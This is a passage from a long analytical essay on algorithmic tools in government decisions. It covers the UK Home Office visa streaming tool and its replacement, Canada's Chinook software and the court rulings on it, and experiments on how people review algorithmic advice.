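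That can't be literally true, since officers granted nearly half of the red applications. Figures for settlement visas, which let people move to Britain for good, also count against it. In the same two months, Croydon granted 72 percent of red settlement applications but only 62.5 percent of amber ones, the opposite of what one would expect if officers had followed the grades. The target for settlement cases was twelve a day whatever the grade. Perhaps the grade mattered less when it didn't affect how many cases officers were expected to decide each day, though there may have been too few cases to show much.

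By 2020 Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. He was less sure that they judged every green one on its merits, given the targets and a grant rate close to 100 percent. The tool would then most likely have harmed applicants in the middle, whose evidence an officer could read either way. Experiments on people who check an algorithm's advice make this influence plausible, but we cannot infer from them how strong it was in Croydon. The Home Office could have found out by hiding the grade from officers in a random sample of cases and comparing the results.

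### How refusals can feed on themselves

The department put nationalities on the suspect list partly because of "adverse events", which included overstaying, illegal work and visa refusals. A red grade could therefore lead to refusals, which could then justify the red grade.

Suppose countries A and B each send 1,000 applicants a year, and the applicants are equally honest. Officers who see no grade refuse 10 percent of them. If officers refuse more than 12 percent of a country's applicants in one year, the country goes on the list the next year, and all its applicants get a red grade. Officers who see a red grade are more suspicious and refuse 20 percent of equally honest applicants.

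1. In the first year, 30 applicants from A who would otherwise have got visas send in forged bank statements. Officers refuse 130 people from A and 100 from B.
2. In the second year nobody from A sends forgeries, but A is now on the list. Officers refuse 200 people from A and 100 from B.
3. A's refusal rate is 20 percent, so A stays on the list in the third year, and in every year after that.

After five years, officers have refused 930 people from A and 500 from B. A has had twice as many refusals as B in every year after the first, so an official who looks at the statistics will conclude that A belongs on the list.

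The result depends partly on how much a red grade raises refusals. If it raised them only from 10 to 11 percent, A would drop off the list after a year. A tool without a cut-off also behaves differently. Suppose a country's refusal rate each year is a fixed 6 percent plus 0.4 times its rate the year before. The rate settles at 10 percent, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The effect of a single bad year fades, so a rate of 30 percent falls to 18, then 13.2, then 11.3. But lasting differences between countries grow. If the fixed part is 9 percent instead of 6, the rate settles at 15 percent, so a gap of three points becomes a gap of five.

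The suspect list, with its automatic red grade, resembles the first version more than the second. But the Home Office did not publish the cut-off or the weight given to refusals, so the claim that some nationalities were stuck on the list is plausible but unproven.

Counting refusals was a mistake in any case, because a refusal records what an officer thought of an applicant, and someone who never travelled cannot have overstayed. People who got a visa provide better evidence. A lender that turns away everyone with a bad score has no such evidence about bad scorers, but the Home Office could have collected it for red applicants. Croydon alone granted about 3,100 red applications in those two months, and the department would have learned how many of those people left on time if it had followed them.

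The Home Office lacked the data to check reliably whether the tool's grades were right. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the department has published no figures since 2020 on how many visa holders have no recorded departure, and that it can't estimate how many overstayers are in the country. It seems to have judged the tool partly by whether officers agreed with it. An internal review in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65 percent of red applications from India and 88 percent of amber ones, and concluded that the sorting criteria "could be tighter". Officers' agreement is poor evidence that a grade is right if the grade influences them.

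### The challenge that no judge decided

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, brought the legal challenge with Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. They first spent a long time extracting information about the tool from the Home Office, according to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which helped pay for the case. JCWI then applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

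JCWI's main argument was race discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race and forbids public bodies to treat people worse because of it. An exception for immigration lets a minister authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously, and a minister had done so. JCWI replied that this authorisation covered only closer scrutiny. If a red grade also made a refusal more likely on the same evidence, nationality was affecting the decision itself, which no minister had authorised.

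The Home Office's defence, as Computer Weekly reported, was that the tool only indicated how much scrutiny an application might need. Confirmation bias mattered legally because the exception in the Act treats examining someone more closely as separate from deciding against them. That may be true when an officer starts with an open mind and takes longer, but it is doubtful when the officer starts with a label that means "likely to be refused".

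JCWI also argued that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, as its barristers explain in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). A judge could have assessed this argument from the rule for compiling the list, without knowing what went on in officers' minds. But English courts set a high bar for irrationality, and the department could have answered that refusals were only one of several kinds of adverse event.

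In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that British immigration officers at Prague Airport had discriminated against Roma who wanted to travel to the UK. JCWI planned to argue that the visa tool was a modern version of the same practice, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Legally, the comparison is apt, since the question in both cases is whether officials treated people worse because of their origin. But visitors who applied online could not see anyone's grade, including their own, whereas travellers at an airport can see whom officers stop and question.

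The court never heard the arguments. In a letter of 3 August 2020, government lawyers said the department would suspend the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Secretary promised to look at "unconscious bias" and the use of nationality, and to disclose assessments of how any new system would affect equality and data protection.

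Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. In EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, JCWI's legal director, Chai Patel, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim". The Home Office told reporters that it did not accept the allegations. The campaigners got the tool withdrawn, which is most of what they wanted. But no judge ruled on whether a grade of this kind goes beyond "more rigorous examination", so the department could decide this for itself when it designed the replacement.

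### Why the sorting escaped ordinary review

An applicant refused a visitor visa received a notice with the officer's reasons, for example that the bank statements did not match the stated salary. The applicant could dispute that reason, but the grade was not among the grounds for refusal in the Immigration Rules. The applicant could not find out whether an officer would have accepted the same bank statements if the application had been graded green.

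Unlike students and some other applicants, visitors also had no right to an administrative review, in which another official checks a refusal for mistakes. In 2017/18 the Home Office processed 6,470 such reviews from abroad and overturned more than a quarter of the refusals. People who ask for a review probably have better cases than those who don't, so the error rate among all refusals was presumably lower. But refusals of visitors were unlikely to be free of mistakes. Even a right of review might not have helped against the tool, because a reviewer looking for an officer's mistakes has no particular reason to question the grade.

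That left applicants with judicial review, which is slow and expensive. Applicants and others served 681 claims over visa matters in 2017/18, and the department conceded 233 of them, accepting that it was at fault. A concession may get one applicant a new decision, but it ends the case before a judge can examine how the software sorted everyone else. Challenging the sorting itself took an organisation with lawyers and outside funding.

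The officer's role mattered in data protection law too, since its special limits on automated decisions mainly concern those that software makes alone.

Poor records, which were the fault of people rather than the software, made all this worse. Guidance from 2012 told officers to write down clearly why they had granted a visa. In 25 of 40 visit cases from Croydon, Bolt's inspectors found incomplete or generic notes. Thirteen used nearly the same template, which recorded the grade and stated that the officer was satisfied with the evidence. Another note recorded extra checks that nobody had done. The inspectors sampled 409 decisions at Croydon and Istanbul, and could not confirm from the papers on file that 81 of them were reasonable.

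The department could have required better case files without a new law, and they would have exposed careless decisions. They would have been less useful for detecting the grade's influence. An officer who doubts a bank statement because the application was graded red will sincerely write that the statement was doubtful, and may not know that the grade caused the doubt.

### The replacement

For its first stopgap the Home Office dropped nationality altogether. Clerks checked each visitor's application against four conditions:

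- the applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the last five years;
- the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's stated annual income;
- the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years;
- the stay would be shorter than a month.

Applicants who met at least three of the criteria counted as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest counted as "complex" and went to a more senior officer.

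These conditions describe the applicant, but some are also proxies for nationality. For a trip that costs £2,000, an applicant needs an income of £20,000, which is common in some countries and rare in others.

The department resumed using nationality to sort applications on 30 October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. The next month it introduced a partly automated tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which compares applications with secret risk profiles that combine nationality with other details. Inspectors asked for the profiles in use at the end of 2022, and 41 of those profiles sent applicants to the complex queue. None of the 41 relied on nationality alone, although some were broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place, on the grounds that about 6 percent of similar visitors had gone on to claim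 asylum.

Neal's inspectors thought CARS was an improvement and that it appeared to comply with equality law. In 81 of the 100 files they sampled, they found no sign that the label had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that the label was taken into account, but staff said this was standard wording. "Complex" is also a better label than "red", because it describes the work an application needs and doesn't predict the decision.

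The label still affects how long applicants wait. Of the visit applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92 percent of the non-complex ones within the promised fifteen working days but only 50 percent of the complex ones, although everyone had paid the same standard fee. Staff also added their own rules. At one centre they had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this rule.

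The feedback loop is weaker than before but still exists. The profiles now draw on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for deception, such as forged documents. An officer's suspicion cannot produce an asylum claim, and refusing more people from a country should reduce the number of claims. Refusals for deception can still feed the loop, because complex applications get more document checks, so officers will find more forgeries among them than among non-complex applications that contain just as many. The department leaves overstaying out of the profiles because the data on it are too unreliable.

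By 2025 there were more than 200 profiles for visitors, according to Tuckett. Between January 2024 and June 2025 CARS marked 896,185 of 4,229,875 visit applications as complex, or 21 percent, compared with 42 percent on the day in 2022 that Neal's inspectors examined, not counting those that officers reclassified later. The Home Office still says that CARS is not a decision-making tool. The inspectors replied that it affects how much scrutiny an application gets, and that people will mistrust it while the profiles remain secret. At the time of the inspection the department was also considering using CARS for work visas.

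Applicants refused a visit visa under such a system stay where they are and can apply again. For people already in Britain, the Home Office has a separate tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for immigration enforcement that can end in removal. This tool is not used to decide visit visas.

The European Union has the closest parallel to the British visa tools. A 2021 regulation on the Visa Information System, the shared database for Schengen visas, provides for an algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators. These can combine nationality with details such as age range and occupation. As in Britain, officials must still assess each applicant individually. The EU may use unusually high refusal rates for particular groups to help define the risks, so the feedback loop that JCWI objected to could arise there too.

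## Canada's Chinook software: what a court can review when refusals are processed in bulk

Canadian judges have ruled repeatedly on refusals that officers prepared with a program called Chinook, whereas no British judge ruled on the software that graded visa applicants. Even so, the Canadian judges have learned little about how officers use Chinook.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its files in a database called the Global Case Management System. An officer has to open several screens to see one application, and the screens load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. IRCC staff therefore built Chinook in Microsoft Excel and first deployed it in March 2018, according to the department's *Processing aids*. Officers may use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

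### What the officer sees

Chinook takes information from the database and sets it out in a spreadsheet, with columns for facts such as age and marital status. An officer can display up to 1,000 files at once, according to *Chinook*, a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The program also offers standard reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. The decision and the reasons then go into the database.

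Chinook can also flag applications. Officers submit keywords and "indicators"; the indicators warn colleagues of trends that worry the department. Some keywords help applicants, for example by marking applications that need a quick answer because the person is travelling to a wedding. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing note for a parliamentary committee, explains that the department withholds the risk terms because they could help people commit fraud. The department does not track worldwide how often officers use these terms. If an application has no flag, the database shows "N/A".

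IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions, although some judges have linked it to artificial intelligence. Unlike the British tool, it does not grade applicants. But the department also says that Chinook displays notes from other automated systems, some of which analyse applications, so an officer may see another program's findings in the spreadsheet.

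IRCC found in December 2020 that Chinook made a sample of overseas offices 18 to 30 percent more efficient. Its *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to less waiting for screens and says officers review applications as thoroughly as before. If a 30 percent gain means 30 percent more applications in the same hours, each one takes about 23 percent less time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether officers only wait less or also read less.

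Officers can type "working notes" into the spreadsheet, which a user manual compares to post-it notes. These notes never reach the database, and they disappear when the officer closes the file at the end of the session. IRCC says this protects privacy by avoiding a second store of personal data. It also means that nobody can produce the officer's spreadsheet by the time an applicant goes to court.

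### What a judge looks at

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* ruling, the judge asks whether the decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasons are coherent and fit the law and the evidence. The judge reads the reasons together with the record, the file that the visa office certifies for the court, but does not reweigh the evidence or decide who deserves a permit. If the judge finds the refusal unreasonable, a different officer normally decides the application again.

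The applicant has to prove an error, and the court presumes that the officer considered everything in the file. Reasons for refusing a visa can also be short, because officers have many applications to decide and foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

This test works best when the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Suppose one officer reads a student's study plan, finds it unconvincing and picks the standard sentence that the studies are "not reasonable" given the student's career. Another officer glances at the columns for age, marital status and previous degree, decides to refuse, and picks the same sentence. The record and the reasons are identical, so a judge has to treat the two refusals alike.

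Judges defer to officers because officers are supposed to have weighed the evidence. How an officer reached a refusal therefore matters, even though one could argue that reasons need only justify the decision, and that a refusal is acceptable whenever the evidence supports it.

Suppose an officer could reasonably grant or refuse each of 100 borderline applications. Officers who read them closely would refuse 40, but an officer who looks only at Chinook's columns refuses all 100 and gives a plausible standard reason each time. Sixty people lose a permit they would otherwise have received, yet a judge who reviews any one refusal will find it reasonable.

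Officers could write misleading reasons long before Chinook, but the program makes such reasons quicker to produce, and the department's deletion of the notes makes them harder to detect.

### The test case that tested nothing

Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to study business administration in Calgary. Her uncle, who lived there, had agreed to pay for everything. An officer in Shanghai refused her a study permit in December 2020. In the notes, the officer counted the uncle as a strong family tie to Canada but also complained that a "third party" was providing all the money. After Ocran sued, the government disclosed that it had used Chinook, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

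In the Federal Court's *Ocran v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2022), the judge took "third party" to mean only that Ocran would not pay for herself. He agreed with her that the officer had wrongly counted her lack of foreign travel against her, and he found that the officer had not explained why her study plan was unreasonable. He considered neither fault serious enough to overturn the refusal.

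The government asked the court to decide whether court records were deficient without the deleted Chinook spreadsheets, and it offered an affidavit about the program. The judge declined because Ocran had not complained about the record, so there was no dispute to settle. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes the case as the department's attempt to get judicial approval for Chinook and says that approval "never came".

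### "Process over substance"

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, planned to install and service lifts in Canada. An officer in Ankara refused him a work permit in March 2022. He argued that artificial intelligence had produced the refusal and that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until the department explained how the software affected results.

A Federal Court judge dismissed *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). The evidence was that an officer had made the decision, although the judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. The judge said the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

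The facts favoured the government because somebody had evidently read the business plan. The officer had written that it set an engineer's pay too low, named no likely clients and left out the cost of a warehouse. Such specific reasons made it easy to treat the software as irrelevant, but it may still be relevant where the reasons for refusal could apply to almost anyone.

The court was also not briefed on how Chinook worked, according to Prehar, a Toronto lawyer, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Prehar believes the government chose to fight this case after settling many others. In a 2024 briefing note, IRCC cites the ruling as confirmation that the use of Chinook is irrelevant, and complains that several judgments have wrongly linked Chinook to artificial intelligence. *Haghshenas* is one of the judgments that made this link.

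Later in 2023, in *Raja*, another judge rejected a complaint about Chinook because the applicant had no evidence that the software had made the process unfair in his own case. Prehar read this as the judge inviting such evidence. But officers do not keep the working notes or the spreadsheet, which would have been obvious places to look for it.

### Standard sentences that do not fit

Applicants have done better when they challenged the reasons themselves. Farshid Safarian, an Iranian engineer, wanted to take an MBA and had a letter from his employer promising a promotion. The officer's notes described him as "single, mobile, not well established", almost exactly what the officer in Shanghai had written about Ocran.

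In *Safarian v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court observed that much of the wording recurs in study permit refusals and appears to come from Chinook. He did not object to standard wording, provided that the officer had considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were "devoid of logic". The officer had counted it against Safarian that he already had a job and that the letter did not mention a higher salary, although people often take an MBA after some years of work.

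At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason, that the degree might not change Safarian's work because the duties in the employer's letter closely matched those of his existing job. Grammond refused to consider this because the officer's notes did not mention it. In 2026 the court applied the same rule in *Bista*, the case of a student from Nepal, as Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister’s counsel can’t replace* reports.

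This rule stops the government from inventing reasons after the applicant has sued, but an officer can still decide to refuse and then choose a reason, because the decision and the reason go into the database together.

Five days after *Safarian*, Grammond addressed that problem more directly in the Federal Court's *Khosravi v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Kimia Khosravi had given up engineering for tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management to open a resort on family land in Iran. The officer refused her application in three standard sentences, writing in one that the course seemed redundant given her earlier studies and work. Grammond inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked boxes to generate the reasons. He did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but warned that a tool that gave officers a "truncated vision" of an application could lead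 to unreasonable decisions. He set the refusal aside.

Khosravi won because the standard sentences conflicted with her evidence. If she had applied for a second engineering course, the same sentences might have been plausible, and the judge would have had much less reason to suspect that the officer had not read her plan.

### The deleted notes

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers tried to find out more. She had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and she wanted to study management in Canada before starting another. The officer doubted that this was a "logical progression". Her refusal and Haghshenas's contain the same sentence, with the same full stop where there should be a comma. The shared error is good evidence that the text was copied, but it doesn't show how carefully either officer read the file.

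The lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies government automation. They argued that the court could not do its job without the working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. They had not formally asked for these documents because the department had not kept them.

In *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with Mehrara's detailed evidence. But Justice Michael Battista sided with the government on Chinook. He held that the record was complete because Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons did not match the evidence, and he could judge that from the reasons and the evidence alone. He said working notes showed an officer's passing thoughts, which were "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", and that judicial review would become unworkable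 if judges had to examine every such thought.

The judgment describes the risk flags in more detail. According to Tao's affidavit, a separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, searches new applications for patterns linked to past fraud or other trouble. Battista accepted that this could introduce bias into Chinook, but the evidence also described safeguards between the two programs. Mehrara's file was marked "N/A", and the officer testified that she did not know what risk indicators were, so Battista concluded that they had played no part in the refusal.

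That conclusion seems right on the evidence, but Battista's argument about the notes is less convincing as a general rule. Mehrara did not need the notes because the fault was visible in the reasons for refusal. Applicants whose refusal reasons look adequate do need such evidence, and they will find it hardest to show that the deleted material was relevant. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such software, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

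Battista recognized part of the difficulty. He wrote that deleting everything each day "may not reflect best practice", especially where an application carries a risk flag, and that a duty to justify public power means little if nobody has "a basic understanding" of how officials use it.

The department could keep a better record without exposing officers' private thoughts. It could log which documents an officer opened, how long each stayed open, and when the officer selected each standard sentence. This would be a modest version of the audit trail Citron proposed in 2008. An officer can open a study plan without reading it, but a log showing that nobody had opened it would be strong evidence for the applicant.

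### Rulings since 2025

The courts' approach has not changed. In *Juarez Lopez v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, a Federal Court case filed in 2025, Justice Grammond found the evidence too weak to show that Chinook had unduly influenced the officer or that the officer "did not really make the decision". Grammond had warned about truncated vision two years before the case was filed.

Another applicant argued in Federal Court that probably no human had been involved, because three entries in the database all carried the time 4:47:48 pm and named no deciding officer. The matching times are weak evidence of this, because Chinook sends decisions and reasons to the database after the officer has prepared them, and a single transfer could stamp several entries at once. For the same reason, the times do not show how long anyone spent on the application.

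Whether a court upholds a refusal with standard wording still depends on how well the wording fits the evidence. In *Dhaliwal v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court upheld a refusal with "brief and rather boilerplate reasons". In another case, it set aside refusals that consisted almost entirely of template statements, but repeated that templates are not wrong in themselves. A claim of "mass refusal" failed in January 2026 in *Kamyab*, which concerned the same kind of work permit as *Haghshenas* (Yazdani, 2026, *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*).

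*Haghshenas* remains the leading authority, according to Law360 Canada. Two Toronto lawyers, Karas and Asadi (2026), read the case narrowly in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. They think it defeats general objections to Chinook but still allows a challenge from an applicant who can link the program to a specific error.

Applicants now see the official reasons sooner. According to Moving2Canada's *Refusals now include officer decision notes*, since 29 July 2025 the department has sent officers' decision notes, sometimes with parts blacked out, when it refuses visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Haghshenas had to ask for his. This helps applicants decide whether to sue or apply again, but the decision notes are the final reasons and do not include the working notes.

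### Did Chinook cause more refusals?

Critics often point to the refusal rate for study permits. The rate was 31 percent in 2016, 33 percent in 2017 and 34 percent in 2018, according to court documents reported by The Logic. It was 40 percent in 2019 and 53 percent in 2020, according to Immigration News Canada. For applicants from India, the rate rose from 34 percent in 2018 to 57 percent in 2020.

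The steepest rise came after the official launch in 2019, which fits the critics' suspicion. A plausible mechanism is that a program that supplies reasons saves officers work mainly on refusals, since they don't have to write reasons for approvals.

But the rate was already rising before Chinook existed, and it rose by only one point in 2018, the year of the pilot. The pandemic disrupted travel and study in 2020. The mix of applicants may also have changed, and nobody can separate these factors from the effect of the software using a national average. The department answered that refusal rates vary from year to year, which is true but does not explain a rise of 19 points in two years.

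Because Chinook was optional and started as a pilot, IRCC could have found out by comparing similar applications that officers handled with and without it, ideally assigned at random. The department's December 2020 study measured efficiency.

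## Experiments on people asked to check an algorithm

The British and Canadian governments both defended their visa software by pointing out that an officer made the decision. Many laws on automated decisions likewise allow software to propose an outcome as long as a person reviews it. This protects applicants only if reviewers notice the software's errors and mostly leave its correct proposals alone, both of which researchers can measure.

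Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's wrong output. People may follow bad advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, or miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act mentions the bias by name and requires companies that supply high-risk systems to help users stay aware of it.

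Selective overriding means reviewers reject the software's output more readily for some groups than for others. For example, a loan officer might overrule refusals of men more often than refusals of equally qualified women, even if the software treats both sexes alike.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 4 percent of the correct decisions.

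- The reviewer corrects 15 of the 50 errors and leaves 35.
- The reviewer also overturns 38 of the 950 correct outputs.
- The total is now 35 + 38 = 73 errors, compared with 50 before the review.

Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so a reviewer who overturns 4 percent of the correct outputs would have to catch more than three quarters of the errors to do more good than harm. To do so without catching more errors, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 15 correct outputs, or about 1.6 percent of them.

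The same person would be useful with worse software. If the software got 200 cases wrong, the review would reduce the errors to 172. If it got only ten wrong, the review would increase them to about 47. So a review that helps when an office first installs a program can become harmful as the program improves, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. If half of the 950 correct outputs concern men and half concern women, the reviewer might wrongly overturn 8 for men and 30 for women, and the overall rate would still be 4 percent. Some errors also matter more than others. If the 15 corrections reversed wrongful refusals and the 38 new errors were all loans to people who later defaulted, applicants might want to keep the reviewer, though the lender would not.

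### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world by what they require people to do.

| What the policy asks for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software must not decide alone | 20 | The EU's data protection regulation | An official who approves everything satisfies the wording |
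| A person keeps the discretion to overrule | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to overrule the software in the wrong cases |
| Human review must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the word, and what the policies suggest rarely helps |

Policies of the last kind usually call for reviewers who have the authority to disagree, understand how the software works and consider all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that any of this works reliably. American judges already have authority to overrule risk scores, and they often use it to jail defendants whose scores favor release. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

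Green blames the bad design of the job. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially if the software gives no usable reasons.

The evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed the matches about three times as often as they were correct.

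Green also objects that promising human review makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

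Human review can also shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the people who check its output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers did investigate badly, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that the chief had said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

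Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suited to the decision. Some uses would be forbidden, and decisions that require a lot of discretion would mostly stay with people. The agency would then test the software and the proposed human review together, first in experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Monitoring would continue after launch.

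Under such a rule, the Home Office couldn't have introduced the streaming tool until it had tested whether a red grade influenced its officers. The tests would take time and money, and a laboratory can't easily reproduce an officer's daily quota. Green accepts that better design may improve human review and says that how much it would do so is an open empirical question.

### Laypeople with a risk score

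*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an early experiment with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants estimated risk for loan applications and for the release of defendants before trial. The researchers showed them a machine-learned model's estimate, presented in several ways.

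The pretrial model used five facts about each defendant, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Green and Chen left out race, as developers of such tools usually do. They built the model from the records of 47,141 people whom American courts had released before trial. Of these people, 29.8 percent were arrested again or missed their court date.

The researchers then tested whether people predicted more accurately with the model, could tell when to rely on it, and used it without bias. Almost every way of presenting the model's estimate improved accuracy. But in every condition, participants misjudged their own accuracy and the model's, did not rely on the model more when it performed better, and showed racial bias in how they used it.

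These results are compatible, because someone who always moves their prediction part of the way towards that of a more accurate model will improve on average without recognising any of the model's errors. The estimate is therefore useful as advice, but the improvement is not evidence that people can guard against the model's mistakes. The participants were not loan officers or judges, and Green and Chen warned against assuming that professionals would behave the same way.

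Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, also examined whether risk scores make officials focus on risk at the expense of other goals. Green later cited this and other experiments as evidence that they do, often without people noticing. A reviewer could therefore correctly judge a prediction to be accurate and still give it too much weight.

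### Hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people who hire or lend for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and they could repay as much of it as they liked.

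The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would work fast and who would repay well. A "generic" version, which received each applicant's gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version received neither.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to get advice from the fair version, 477 to get advice from the generic one, and 460 to decide alone. The advice consisted of a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Participants knew which version they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

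| Average result | No advice | Generic advice | Fair advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by applicants the software recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by applicants the software recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did about as well as chance, and the software's advice did not help them. Even when the software rated one applicant two full grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The software's lead over them is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 528 applicants. Still, the professionals ignored most of its output, good or bad, rather than accepting it blindly.

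The software still influenced the professionals, who chose Italians less often with the generic version. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, and the fair version removed this preference. Accounts of the generic version's effect on gender bias differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic version turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The body of the longer report describes a reduced bias against men overall and a reversal among male participants. In both accounts, software that favoured men moved choices towards men.

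German participants still favoured Germans when they used the fair version. The researchers had asked all participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected choices about as strongly with advice as without it. So participants did not correct the generic version's bias, and they kept their own when they used the fair one.

Participants followed the two versions of the software equally often and rated them as equally fair, although they knew that one used gender and nationality. How much they said they had relied on the software was also unrelated to how often they had followed it. An official who sincerely testifies that a program did not influence a decision may therefore be mistaken, so this testimony alone is weaker evidence for a court than it seems.

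The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a bank. The participants chose between strangers based on six facts, had no documents to check and risked only a few euros. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of them said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and a way to learn whether their decisions had been right. The experiment gave them neither, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who have both.

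Officials in real offices also respond to some outputs more than others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, an error does the most harm when it makes an ordinary family look extremely dangerous or extremely safe.

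### When review worked

The best recent evidence for human review comes from debt collection. When an American is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, but someone must first check the paperwork. The court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy debts. The court should have refused the judgment in 4 percent of them, for example because the claim was too old, and reduced the amount in another 10 percent.

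An assistant built around a large language model checks seven legal requirements. It first searches the filings for relevant passages, and a program confirms that each quotation appears there. The model writes a recommendation, with links to the passages, only after this check. The reviewer can open the page and see, for example, whether the date of the last payment matches the one the assistant gives.

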